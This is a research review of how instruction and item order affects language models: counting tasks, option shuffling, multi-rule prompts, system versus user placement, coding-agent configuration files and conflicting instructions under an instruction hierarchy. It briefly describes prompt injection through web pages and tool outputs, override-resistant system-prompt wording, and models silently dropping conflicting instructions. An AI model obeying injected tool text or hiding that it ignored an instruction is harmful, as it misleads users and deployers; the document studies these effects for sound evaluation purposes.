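The largest recent effects come from tasks in which every item counts toward the answer. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 models lists of 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels was more common, such as whether more reviews were positive or negative. The true split was always 1,100 to 900, and the lists included only texts that two of the models had classified correctly one at a time.

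One experiment compared a random order with six deliberate arrangements, such as putting all the majority items first, last or in the middle. The gap between the best and worst arrangements was 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70 for GPT-5.4 nano and 91 for Gemma 4 26B. Most models did best with the majority first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 gave no valid answer in about 90% or more of runs, so little can be concluded from their gaps.

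Some of each gap is due to chance, because each deliberate arrangement had only 30 runs (five tasks, two choices of majority label and three samples of texts). If a model answered 70% of runs correctly whatever the order, seven arrangements tested this way would still show a gap of roughly 20 points. The smallest of the reliable gaps is about twice that, so order clearly matters here, but the figures are rough.

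The arrangements are also extreme, so the test turns incomplete reading into a very large order effect. A model that reads only the first 200 items is always right when the majority comes first and always wrong when it comes last, a gap of 100 percentage points. In a random order, the same model would be right about 92% of the time, because the first 200 items would be a fair sample.

The models' written reasoning suggests that incomplete reading was common. The researchers read 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers, and in 72% of them the model mainly went through items from the start of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. Across four models with readable reasoning, only 30 runs mentioned every item number, and 29 of those gave the right answer. However, written reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model computes, so a model may process items that it doesn't mention.

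A shop may sort its reviews by star rating, and a company may sort complaints by type. The grouped arrangements are more relevant than the random one to someone summarizing a list like these. Gaps of 40 points or more greatly exaggerate the likely variation for a list in no particular order.

### Memorized questions and a doubtful outlier

If the original order of a test's answer options is arbitrary, shuffling them should not lower average accuracy. When accuracy does fall, the original order must have had some advantage. The model may have seen the question during training and learned which option was correct in that layout, or the correct answers may tend to be in positions the model favors.

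Guan and colleagues compared original and shuffled orders on three tasks: recognizing paraphrases, choosing the better of two written answers and finding the most relevant passage. Shuffling lowered F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses, in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest relative drop was for GPT-4o mini, from 0.55 to 0.48, when it chose between written answers. Such a consistent drop is hard to explain by noise, but the comparison doesn't show why the original order did better.

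*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) used shuffling to look for memorized questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 1.1 to 1.5 points higher in the original order than in shuffled ones in all four comparisons. The gap could come from memorization or from the model's strong position bias. The open models in the study showed no sign of memorization. An experimenter can avoid the effects of memorization by comparing several shuffled orders with one another and leaving out the original.

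In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), a single shuffle of the options lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on medical questions by 27 to 45 points, a result so far from other published findings that it needs checking. The model chose the same option before and after the shuffle only slightly more often than random guessing would. Extreme position bias would produce this pattern, but so would a scoring program that failed to update the answer letters after the shuffle.

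### Which tasks show large effects

When a model chooses among a few answers, order should matter most if two of them seem almost equally likely. In the version of Fitch's test with a guideline and an update, placing a text first multiplied the odds of its word by 1.7. A shift of that size reverses a 1.3-to-1 preference but only reduces a 10-to-1 preference to about 6-to-1. This would explain why Hanna and Feng's models flipped less on the easier science questions, and why more capable models generally flip less.

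Two Gemini models show the same contrast in tool selection. Reordering the tool descriptions had no effect when the request made clear which tool to use. On a harder set from Paruchuri and colleagues, where the models chose correctly only 77% to 78% of the time, the flip rates were 52% and 55%.

Order effects also tend to be small when the answer is easy to find in the input. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models finished chains of reasoning for competition mathematics problems, with the lines shuffled, and asked for the answers. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell only from 91.3% to 90.9%. Finished chains often state the answer, so the model may not have needed to follow the steps. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that in lists of compatible instructions, an instruction's position typically explained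 less than 0.1% of the variation in whether models followed it.

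## Compatible instructions listed in different orders

Suppose a shop asks a model to write a notice about its new opening hours and adds three rules: "Write in French. Stay under 80 words. End with our phone number." A second prompt lists the same rules in reverse. Any notice that follows all three rules complies with both prompts. Many different notices could do this, so the model's responses to the two prompts can differ. But if the model keeps to the word limit under the first prompt and regularly exceeds it under the second, its order dependence is unwarranted.

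Rules like these apply to the finished text and don't conflict, so researchers can shuffle them and count any consistent change in compliance as an order effect. They usually report the share of individual rules that a model follows, the share of answers that follow every rule, or both. The second figure falls quickly as lists grow. If a model follows each of three rules 90% of the time, independently, only 73% of its answers follow all three.

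### Putting the hardest rules first

In *Order Matters: Investigate the Position Bias in Multi-constraint Instruction Following*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to list rules by difficulty. They added seven rules to each of 200 requests, using ten combinations of rules and 12 kinds of order, which made 24,000 prompts. The rules covered features such as length, language, keywords and punctuation, and a program checked whether each answer followed them.

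They scored the difficulty of a type of rule by how often models broke it. They then described each order with an index,

(C − D) / (number of pairs),

where C counts the pairs of rules in which the harder one comes first, and D the pairs in which the easier one does. The index is 1 when the rules run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest. If three rules appear in the order hardest, easiest, middle, two pairs have the harder rule first and one does not, so the index is 1/3.

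Most of the six models did better with harder rules first. With seven rules, the gap between the hardest-first and easiest-first orders was about 5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and nearly 8 for Llama-3-8B. The share of Llama-3-8B's answers that followed all seven rules rose from 2.0% to 3.5%. Order clearly affected Llama-3-70B's performance when the list grew to nine rules. The models always generated the most probable token, so run-to-run variation should account for little of these differences.

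Zeng and colleagues also tried a conversation in which the user made the request first and then added one rule per message. They scored only the final answer. The table shows the percentage of rules that Llama-3-8B followed in each setting, with the rule types in the published order of difficulty, hardest first.

| Type of rule | One prompt, easy first | One prompt, hard first | One rule per message, easy first | One rule per message, hard first |
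|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 27.5 | 30.0 | 62.6 | 44.1 |
| Language | 28.2 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| No commas | 23.3 | 53.1 | 54.2 | 69.6 |
| Format | 71.1 | 78.0 | 21.6 | 81.4 |
| Keywords | 68.6 | 77.2 | 57.8 | 85.1 |
| Capital letters | 49.6 | 59.2 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Opening and ending | 62.9 | 57.4 | 10.8 | 72.6 |
| Required content | 81.2 | 74.6 | 16.6 | 87.2 |
| All rules | 53.3 | 61.0 | 44.5 | 70.7 |

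The published percentages imply that, in the single prompt, language and comma rules accounted for nearly two thirds of the net improvement, although they made up only a seventh of the rules tested. Length rules hardly improved, even though they rank as the hardest.

Part of this looks like primacy. Putting hard rules first also puts easy rules last, and Llama followed the two easiest types less often in that order. But rules about capital letters also tended to come late, and Llama followed them more often. The difficulty ranking only partly fits Llama, which broke rules about capital letters more often than format or keyword rules, which rank as harder.

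The position bias was nearly reversed in the conversation. Compliance with content rules rose from 17% to 87% when they came late, while compliance with length rules fell when they came early. The hard-to-easy order worked best in both settings, but mainly because models followed early rules well in the single prompt and late rules well in the conversation. "Put hard rules first" therefore summarizes these results more than it explains them.

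To look for an explanation, Zeng and colleagues estimated how much each rule influenced Llama-3-8B's answers. They defined a prompt token's importance as how much an answer token's probability drops when the prompt token is missing. They approximated this drop with gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in the input. The rules as a whole had the most influence when listed from hard to easy. Content rules and rules about the opening and ending were exceptions, and the model also followed these two types less often in that order.

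The match between an instruction's measured influence and the model's compliance doesn't show which causes which. If an answer is in French, the instruction to write in French helps predict almost every word. Following an instruction may therefore raise its measured influence, whatever led the model to follow it.

### Longer lists and different models

System prompts can contain far more than seven rules. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words, and counted each word as one instruction. At 500 instructions, the best model followed 68%. The models tended to follow earlier instructions more often than later ones.

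The strength of this primacy effect depended on the length of the list. Kutomanov (2026) explains in *Instruction Capacity* that Jaroslawicz and colleagues measured the effect by dividing the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. The ratio was close to 1 with few instructions, peaked at 150 to 200, and levelled out again in the longest lists. This is probably because models can follow nearly every instruction in a short list but miss instructions throughout a very long one. The ratio does not show how many instructions are affected, since error rates of 2% and 6% give a ratio of 3, and so do 20% and 60%.

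These list lengths are out of date. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, which describes a 2026 version of the test, models improved about tenfold in a year. If primacy is strongest when a list approaches the limit of what a model can handle, it probably now peaks at longer lists.

Not every model favors early instructions. Kutomanov describes a similar test by a different Li and colleagues, in which models had to include 3 to 20 given words. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-13B more often included the early words, whereas Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B more often included the late ones. In Zeng and colleagues' single prompts, however, Llama-3-8B did better when the language and comma rules came early, so its position bias seems to depend on the kind of rule or on how the prompt presents the list.

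*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used rules closer to those in business prompts, such as keeping sentences under 25 words and avoiding unsupported superlatives. The researchers shuffled lists of 1 to 20 rules and gave five models 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews, FAQ entries and internal memos. They found both primacy and recency effects, and the models had different weaknesses.

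Their position measure can show a primacy effect where none exists. They calculate the compliance rate at position p by averaging over all lists with at least p rules, so the first position includes every list, while the twentieth includes only the longest. Suppose a model follows 95% of the rules in ten-rule lists and 75% in twenty-rule lists, regardless of position. With equal numbers of each, the first position scores 85% and the twentieth 75%. Comparing positions within lists of the same length avoids the problem. The recency effects are more convincing in this respect, because mixing list lengths would make late rules look worse.

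Some of their rules are also hard to follow together. One asks for two or three paragraphs, and another asks for a body organized into lists. When a prompt contains both, a change in compliance may reflect how the model resolves the conflict between them.

### System prompt or user message

Developers also choose which message to put their rules in. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models 10 to 160 rules for writing a short essay, such as words to include or avoid, and placed the same rules either in the system prompt or in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message had these effects on compliance:

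| Model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | +6.6 |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear effect |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 |
| Gemini Flash | −8.7 |

The rules came before the essay task in both versions, so the versions differed mainly in the type of message. Models may rank system prompts and user messages differently, so this experiment is better evidence about rank, or about how models learned to treat each type of message, than about position bias.

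The smallest of these differences, 1.8 points for Qwen 27B, may be noise. Eliav's margins of error are narrow enough to distinguish it from zero, but with so few essays, that is only possible if every rule check counts as a separate observation. The 160 checks on each essay are related, since one badly written essay can fail many of them. Kutomanov cites work showing that such relationships can make the true standard error up to three times as large. If it were three times as large here, the Qwen 27B result would no longer be distinguishable from zero, but the three larger differences probably still would be.

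Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied whether agents checking 50 files followed an instruction to open them individually instead of in one batch. Shin reports that the content of the request explained 35.8% of the variation in compliance, while position explained 8.9%. Position covered whether the instruction appeared in the system prompt, the user's message or the tool layer, and whether it was repeated, but the study did not vary the order of instructions in a list.

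The two percentages come from different experiments, and each depends on the alternatives Shin chose to compare. The content ranged from a plain "check these files" to an explicit "do NOT batch read". Two similar wordings would probably have explained much less of the variation. Much of the position effect seems to involve the tool layer, where compliance was 26%, against 55% in Shin's comparison. Some of that drop may be appropriate, since OpenAI's hierarchy gives tool results no authority of their own. The finding is a good reason to improve an unclear instruction before moving it, but it doesn't establish how much content matters relative to position in general.

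### A null result from coding agents

The strongest evidence against a large order effect comes from software development, where many teams keep a file of coding conventions for a coding agent to read at the start of each session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that tested whether the layout of such files affects compliance. The file told the agent to put the comment "// @tracked" at the start of every function (a block of code that performs one task) it wrote or changed. A program then checked 16,050 functions for the comment.

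The comment is a good marker because the agent never added it by chance. In sessions without a configuration file, it appeared in none of 1,669 functions. It is also easy to write, so an omission is unlikely to mean that the agent misunderstood the instruction or couldn't follow it.

To test position, McMillan moved the instruction within a 250-line file and ran 50 sessions for each of five places.

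| Line of the instruction | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67.7% |
| 63 | 63.2% |
| 128 | 64.0% |
| 187 | 64.0% |
| 250 | 61.8% |

A statistical test found no detectable effect of position (p = 0.83) and no sign of the U shape in *Lost in the Middle*. Tests with 100-line and 500-line files gave no sign that position mattered more in longer files. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable model than those in Zeng and colleagues' study, and did realistic work. A developer with a similar setup has little reason to expect a large benefit from moving a rule to the top of the file.

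The result does not prove that position has no effect. A p-value of 0.83 means that, if position made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large 83% of the time. It does not mean there is an 83% probability of no effect. A study with very few sessions would usually give a high p-value even if the effect were real.

A Bayes factor addresses the question more directly. It compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

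BF₁₀ = P(data | an effect) / P(data | no effect).

For file size, McMillan obtained a Bayes factor of 0.096, meaning the data were about ten times more probable if size had no effect than under the alternative he specified. The evidence that a contradictory rule in a second file had no effect was similarly strong. The finding on position had no such support, so McMillan describes it as a failure to detect an effect, not as evidence that there is none.

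McMillan also concludes that the study rules out position effects larger than about 6 points, which is too strong for the comparison between the top and bottom of the file. The observed difference was a drop of 5.9 points, and 6 points is the margin of error around it. The range therefore runs from about zero to a drop of nearly 12 points, and accounting for similarities between functions from the same session would widen it. In McMillan's simulations, the test had a 99% chance of detecting a 10-point shift, so an effect that large is unlikely, but a drop of a few points remains quite possible.

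### Lower compliance later in a session

Compliance depended more on what the agent was doing and how much it had already written. The agent added the comment to 71% of functions when building an analytics page but only 45% when reworking an existing sidebar. Across the main set of sessions, each additional function reduced the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that starts with an 80% chance of adding the comment (odds of 4 to 1) has a 69% chance (odds of about 2.2 to 1) after ten more functions.

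The decline was uneven and varied by task. The odds did not fall overall when the agent added a login system, but they fell by about 17% per function on the analytics page. In one kind of file for that page, the agent marked 98% of the first three functions, 66% of the next twelve and 14% of later ones. In sessions where the agent failed to mark at least one function, the first it missed was typically the fourth, but it still marked 55% of the functions after its first miss.

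McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it, so it needs confirmation. It also appeared with Claude Opus 4.6 and on a second code project, which makes a chance finding less likely. The cause is unknown. The kinds of function changed over a session, and some may be easier to overlook. The instruction also moved further back in the input as the agent worked, but McMillan did not vary that distance independently.

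### Reconciling the results

The agent left out the comment in about a third of functions, so a better position had plenty of room to help. The scores therefore don't support the explanation that the null result occurred because the task was too easy for position to matter.

The type of rule is a more promising explanation. McMillan tested one rule, while Zeng and colleagues averaged over many, and the effect they found was concentrated in a few types. Compliance with language rules changed by 39 points between the extreme orders, but compliance with length rules changed by only 2.5. McMillan's study could easily have missed an effect of 2.5 points. If order affects his marker more like a length rule than a language rule, the two studies are compatible.

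Zeng and colleagues also rearranged more text than McMillan did. They reordered the whole list, which changed what came before and after every rule, while McMillan moved a single line and left most of the surrounding text in place. If interactions between neighboring rules cause part of the order effect, his method would reveal less of that effect.

Load probably also matters, but the number of rules is a poor measure of it. Kutomanov found that GPT-4o mini could apply 37 or 38 simple word replacements at once with 95% accuracy, while Llama-3-8B followed only about half to two thirds of seven varied writing rules. A recent model may handle a long configuration file more easily than an older model handles a short list of awkward rules. This would fit the rise and fall of primacy that Jaroslawicz and colleagues found.

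Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. If a model follows about two thirds of its instructions, a 3-point gap between the first and second halves of a list explains only about 0.1% of the variation in compliance. The figure of less than 0.1% from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* therefore does not rule out a small effect. Even the gap of nearly 8 points for Llama-3-8B corresponds to only about 0.6%. The remaining variation comes from everything else that affects whether a model follows a rule, including the rule's difficulty and chance.

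Finally, the 250-line file in McMillan's test contained roughly two to three thousand tokens, so moving the rule from top to bottom changed its distance from the agent's work by no more than that. An agent that writes 15 functions and reads other files can add far more text after the rule. If distance contributes to the decline within a session, the rule's place in the file would matter little compared with the amount of work that follows it.

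## Contradictory instructions: which one is followed

A model given both "reply in English" and "reply in French" has to drop one of them. If the prompt gives neither priority, the model has little basis for choosing except what each instruction asks for, who wrote it and where it appears in the prompt.

### Three rules for settling a contradiction

A reader could settle a contradiction by following the later instruction, the earlier one, or the one from the source with more authority. Each is right in some cases.

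A customer who says "A latte, please. No, make it a tea" wants tea, so the later instruction replaces the earlier one. OpenAI's rule for conflicting messages of the same rank is also to follow the later one.

Someone might tell an assistant, "Get me out of this meeting at five, even if I ask to stay", and then say at 4:55, "Give me another half hour." The assistant should follow the earlier instruction, because the speaker anticipated the later one and said to ignore it.

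When instructions come from different people, the rank of each person matters. If an airline tells its support agent never to waive the change fee and a passenger tells the agent to waive it, the airline's rule should hold regardless of which instruction comes last. OpenAI's hierarchy gives the same result because it ranks the deployer, here the airline, above the user.

Swapping two contradictory instructions should change a model's answer if it always follows the later one or always follows the earlier one. A model that follows the higher-ranked instruction should change its answer only if both have the same rank.

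*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) traces the instruction hierarchy to Wallace and colleagues (2024), who proposed that models rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. Security is a major reason for such a ranking. A web page can contain an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, which is an example of prompt injection. An agent reads the page after the user's request, so a model that always followed the latest instruction would obey the injected instruction.

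Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether models follow the system prompt when the user's message contradicts it. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. One rule went in the system prompt, and the other went in the user's message with the task. Each pair was tested in both arrangements, which made 1,200 prompts. Given only one rule, the six models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. Given both, they followed the system prompt's rule in 10% to 46% of replies, depending on the model and averaged over several versions of the prompt. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" helped most models, but the best result was 64%, for GPT-4o. Appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced the models more than the division into system and user messages did.

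The most capable models in that test were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates are out of date. The test also can't show why models scored badly, because the system prompt's rule always came first and the user's rule came later, next to the task. A model that favored recent text would score as badly as one that ignored message types.

### Separating position, role and label

In ordinary use, when an instruction comes from a different source, its position and chat role both change. The chat role is the type of message that carries the instruction (system, user or tool). Its label, such as a line reading "Operator policy for this deployment," may change too. Laddha and colleagues kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied position, role and label separately. For example, they sent a deployer's policy either in a real system message or as the same labeled text in a user message,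 and either before or after the instruction that contradicted it.

The tests used 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five instructions that could not all be followed in one reply. The instructions conflicted over which tool to call first, where to save a file, how to format the output, what order to run three steps in, or whether to carry out a restricted action. A program checked which instruction each reply followed. The 14 models have 0.6 to 122 billion parameters and come from three families with downloadable weights: Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The 12 Qwen models ran both with and without written reasoning, while the two gpt-oss models always reason, making 26 configurations. Together they produced 1,887,356 replies. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below cover only "decided" replies, those that followed exactly one of the competing instructions.

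In one five-way scenario, the model had to write the data a web service returns for a request about accounts. The table lists the five instructions about field names in the order the model received them. The task came between the tool result and the saved note.

| Source | Message type | Required style | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's policy | System | camelCase | accountId |
| Repository configuration | Same system message | PascalCase | AccountId |
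| User | User | kebab-case | account-id |
| Tool result | Tool | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | ACCOUNT_ID |
| Saved note from an earlier session | User | snake_case | account_id |

Following the latest instruction would produce account_id, and following the earliest would produce accountId. Under the hierarchy, the system message takes priority, but its two rules contradict each other, so either accountId or AccountId would be acceptable. Qwen3-8B, without written reasoning, wrote ACCOUNT_ID, which is the tool result's style.

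That choice seems to fit none of the three rules, but the model had called the tool again before it answered and received the same instruction a second time, so the tool's instruction was then the latest text in its input. A single reply isn't enough to establish that this order was the reason for the choice, but it does show that an agent can change the order of its instructions by its own actions.

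Laddha and colleagues tested three-way and five-way conflicts directly because results for pairs don't determine the results for larger sets. Their example has two imaginary models and three instructions, A, B and C. The first model ranks them A, B, C 50% of the time, B, A, C 20% of the time and C, B, A 30% of the time. The second ranks them A, B, C 20% of the time, B, A, C 50% of the time and C, A, B 30% of the time. Given only two of the instructions, both models follow A over B 50% of the time, A over C 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Given all three, the first model most often follows A, and the second most often follows B.

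The outcomes of real conflicts were hard to predict. Even a forecast based on the observed results for each set of sources in each order correctly identified which instruction was followed in only 44% to 70% of replies. The rest depended on the scenario, the position of the task and chance.

### One message or several

In one experiment, Laddha and colleagues gave models two contradictory instructions, one from the user and one from a saved note. They put both instructions in the message that contained the task, or put each in its own message before the task, and tried both orders. The first two rows of the table show the percentage of times the models followed whichever instruction came first. Each range covers all configurations in a family.

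| The two instructions | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's line and saved note, one message | 72–90 | 80–95 | 75–76 |
| User's line and saved note, separate messages | 25–48 | 23–63 | 53 |
| Two lines from the user, a tool or a note, separate messages, task in varying places | 11–31 | 19–40 | 42–49 |
| Deployer's policy first, then a line from the user, a tool or a note | 6–17 | 12–42 | 63–76 |

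When the contradictory lines were in one message, every configuration followed the first line more often. Splitting the same lines into two messages lowered the first line's share by 20 to 61 percentage points, and most configurations then followed the later line more often.

When the deployer's policy and the repository configuration shared a system message, each with its own label, the models followed whichever came first 64% to 89% of the time. A missing label therefore can't be the main reason models followed the first instruction. It may have contributed when the user's line came after the note in the same message, because the user's line had no label in this experiment and a model could have read it as part of the note.

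A new message may suggest that time has passed, so its contents would look like an update, whereas two lines in one message appear to have been written together. This could also explain why Qwen 3 models followed the later of two lines 17 to 29 points less often when both came before the task than when the task came first or between them. An instruction that comes after the task looks more like a correction to it.

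Under OpenAI's tie-breaker, a model should follow the later of two messages of equal rank, but the gpt-oss models did so only 47% of the time. I wouldn't count this as a clear violation. The saved note was marked as coming from an earlier session, so placing it last did not make it the user's most recent wish. A model that always followed the user would also score 50% if the user's message came last in half the trials, so a figure near 50% doesn't mean that a model chose at random.

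The preference for the first line may be specific to instructions. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave open models contradictory evidence in one prompt, and the models generally relied more on the source placed later.

In the earlier example of a system prompt with two contradictory language rules, the models that Laddha and colleagues tested would probably tend to follow the first one, which requires English. A deployer who added the second rule to correct the first would get the opposite of what they wanted.

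### An override that failed at the bottom of a prompt

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case of this kind from commercial document review, in a system that uses one language model to improve another's prompt. The prompt contained an emphatic instruction to read a reference file before doing anything else. In a test environment without file access, the agent kept trying to open the file, and four test cases timed out.

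The optimizing model added a plainly worded instruction below the old one, telling the agent not to call file tools when they were unavailable. This fixed two of the four cases. A new version, labeled a "superseding priority override" and placed above the old instruction, fixed all four.

Wahi attributes the result to the agent reading the old instruction first and starting the tool call before it reached the override. A language model can't do this, because it processes the whole prompt before it produces its first output token. A preference for the first of two contradictory lines in the same message would explain the result better.

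But the experiment doesn't show that position was responsible. The second override also had stronger wording, told the agent not to retry, and told it to analyze the text in the prompt instead. Wahi ran each version once, on models from one commercial family. Rerunning an unchanged set of tests typically moved the result by up to one case, so an improvement of two cases is only slightly larger than the usual variation between runs.

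### When models follow the deployer's rule

Under the instruction hierarchy, a deployer's policy in the opening system message should override later text that contradicts it. Only the gpt-oss models followed the policy in most of their decided replies (last row of the table above).

Comparing the last two rows helps separate the effect of an instruction's rank from that of its position. The gpt-oss models followed the deployer's policy more often than they followed the first of two lines from other sources, so the policy's rank seems to have helped. This fits their training, since OpenAI trained them to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. Qwen 3 models followed the policy even less often than other early lines, so a preference for later text can't fully explain why they often didn't follow it.

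The gpt-oss figures are lower when they include replies that followed neither instruction. These models often asked for missing information instead of acting. Across all usable replies, the 120-billion-parameter version followed the deployer's policy 51% of the time and the 20-billion-parameter version 35%.

The system message could even be a disadvantage. When the task was to call a tool or save a file, all 26 configurations followed a policy placed first less often if it was in the system message than if the same labeled text was in a user message, by 6 to 49 points. This may be because, as Laddha and colleagues note, the software for all three families inserts the tool descriptions into the system or developer message, so a policy moved there sits beside them. No configuration showed a clear drop in formatting tasks, which involve no such tools.

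Tool descriptions are probably not the whole explanation. Tasks about step order and restricted actions also involve tools, and on those tasks the gpt-oss models followed the policy 19 to 26 percentage points more often when it was in the real developer message. The benefit of the developer role was clearer when the policy came last. The gpt-oss models then followed it 88% of the time as a developer message, compared with 54% to 63% as labeled user text.

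Tests with short prompts may overstate how often models follow a deployer's policy. For 50 scenarios, Laddha and colleagues also placed each instruction in the middle of realistic text, such as a 200-word system prompt or a page of notes. This lowered compliance with the policy from 76% to 46% for the smaller gpt-oss model and from 85% to 70% for the larger one. For the 122-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 without written reasoning, compliance fell from 47% to 15%, though it rose in a few other Qwen configurations.

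*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorts eight models into those that favor the system message, those that favor the user and those for which the type of message makes no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal state still indicated which side it would follow. Adjusting that state raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. This shows that a model can represent the conflict without giving the system message priority, although the adjustment was tested on only one model and four conflicts.

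### Stated priorities and written reasoning

A prompt can also state which instruction takes precedence. Laddha and colleagues gave two contradictory instructions different priority numbers from 1 to 6 and added a rule that the lower number takes precedence. Without written reasoning, the Qwen models followed the correct instruction between 51% and 94% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that ignored the numbers.

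Written reasoning improved this at 9 of the 12 Qwen sizes, by up to 26 points. The 122-billion-parameter model rose from 76% to 95%. In one published example, it compared priority 2 with priority 4 in its reasoning, noted that lower numbers take precedence, and applied the right rule. The runs with reasoning also used different settings for picking tokens at random, so reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

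The improvement from reasoning can disappear when the count includes replies that followed neither instruction. Among replies that followed one of the two, reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's share of correct choices from 70% to 77%, but among all usable replies it lowered the share from 57% to 52%. Qwen 3.5 improved at six of seven sizes even when the researchers counted every unfinished reply as a failure. No configuration reliably followed the stated priority in 95% of usable replies.

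Reasoning had mixed effects when the ranking depended on message types alone. It raised compliance with a deployer's policy in four of five Qwen 3 sizes and lowered it in five of seven Qwen 3.5 sizes, by up to 13 points in either direction. Reasoning seems to help a model follow a ranking more when the prompt states it than when the prompt leaves it implicit.

Whichever instruction the models followed, they rarely mentioned the other. In two-way conflicts, at most 2.9% of decided replies pointed out the contradiction or expressed doubt about it. In one exception, Qwen3.5-27B listed five contradictory instructions and explained that it would follow the user's because it was the most immediate and explicit. The researchers detected such replies by searching for fixed phrases, so they may have missed some. Geng and colleagues also found that models rarely acknowledged a conflict. A user who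 sees only the finished work therefore usually has no sign that the model dropped an instruction.

### Evidence from closed models

All 14 models in the study by Laddha and colleagues have open weights, and most of the instructions were single English lines that Claude Opus 5 agents wrote for the test. Commercial services add system prompts and handle inputs in ways that outside researchers can't see, so the results may not apply to those services.

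In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the AI security company HiddenLayer tested 19 closed and 13 open model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, running each conflict five times. Some conflicts set the system prompt against the user, who might ask for a word that the system prompt forbids. Others set the user against an instruction hidden in a tool's output. The table shows how often models followed the higher-ranked side, in percent.

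| Model | System over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Average of closed configurations | 88.7 | 79.3 |
| Average of open configurations | 78.6 | 55.5 |

These scores are far higher than those in *Control Illusion*, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the ones in the table.

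High averages can hide specific weaknesses. Across all 32 configurations, models obeyed a system prompt banning all tool calls only 53% of the time, but they obeyed a ban on one tool 90% of the time. When a tool's output contained an instruction to change the format or language of the reply, models resisted it only about half the time.

On a shared set of direct requests to break a rule, average compliance with the system prompt rose from 78% to 93% when the rule came with clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. The rule stayed in the system prompt, so the improvement came from clearer wording, not a new position. The stronger wording of Wahi's second override may likewise explain much of its effect.

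McCauley and colleagues did not vary the order of the instructions. The system prompt came before the user's message, which came before the tool's output, so the higher-ranked instruction was always the earlier one. A model that followed the earliest instruction regardless of its source would have passed both tests. The high scores do show that the best closed models don't simply follow the latest text, but testing whether they follow instructions by rank would require conflicts in which the higher-ranked instruction comes last.

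## Carrying out steps when the order changes the result

Three cups stand in places 1, 2 and 3 on a table, with a ball under the cup in place 1. "Swap the cups in places 1 and 2, then swap the cups in places 2 and 3" moves the ball to place 2 and then to place 3. In the reverse order, the first swap involves two empty cups and the second moves the ball to place 2. The swaps don't commute, so the failure to look for is a model giving the same answer for both orders.

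### Which steps can change places

In most tasks, some steps have to happen in a fixed order and others don't. Suppose a user tells an agent, "Rename draft.txt to report.txt, create an empty draft.txt for next month, and send report.txt to Maria." The agent has to rename the file first, because report.txt doesn't exist until it does. If it creates the new draft.txt first, it either gets an error because the file already exists or overwrites this month's draft. After renaming, it can create and send in either order, because neither step uses anything the other changes, so two of the six orders do what the user wants.

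Some wrong orders do more damage than others. If the agent tries to send report.txt before the file exists, it gets an error message and can recover. If it starts by creating a new, empty draft.txt on a system that overwrites files without confirmation, it erases this month's text. It then renames the empty file to report.txt and sends it to Maria. Every command succeeds, so no error message alerts the agent. It can't restore the draft without a backup, and it can't take back the email.

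*A Mīmāmsā Inspired Framework for Instruction Sequencing in AI Agents* (Srinivasan, 2025) formalizes such dependencies by splitting each instruction into an action and the objects it acts on. In "pick rice, cook rice in pot, add rice to dish", the last step needs the rice to be cooked already. Steps that share an object do not always need a fixed order. An agent can print report.txt before or after emailing it, because neither step changes the file.

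Srinivasan also gives the example of a robot painting ten fence panels with a primer and two coats of paint. Each panel needs its three layers in order, but the robot can finish one panel at a time or prime all ten first. With only two panels, 20 of the 720 possible orders of the six steps are correct.

Users rarely state these dependencies, so the agent has to infer them from what each step does. According to the survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), some benchmarks test whether agents can tell which tool calls can run at the same time and which must run in order.

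### Keeping track of the state

A model can be sensitive to order and still act incorrectly, because the effect of a step can depend on the combined result of all the earlier steps. For example, "Swap cups 2 and 3" moves the ball only if the ball is in place 2 or 3. In a state-tracking task, a model receives a starting state and a series of updates and has to work out the final state.

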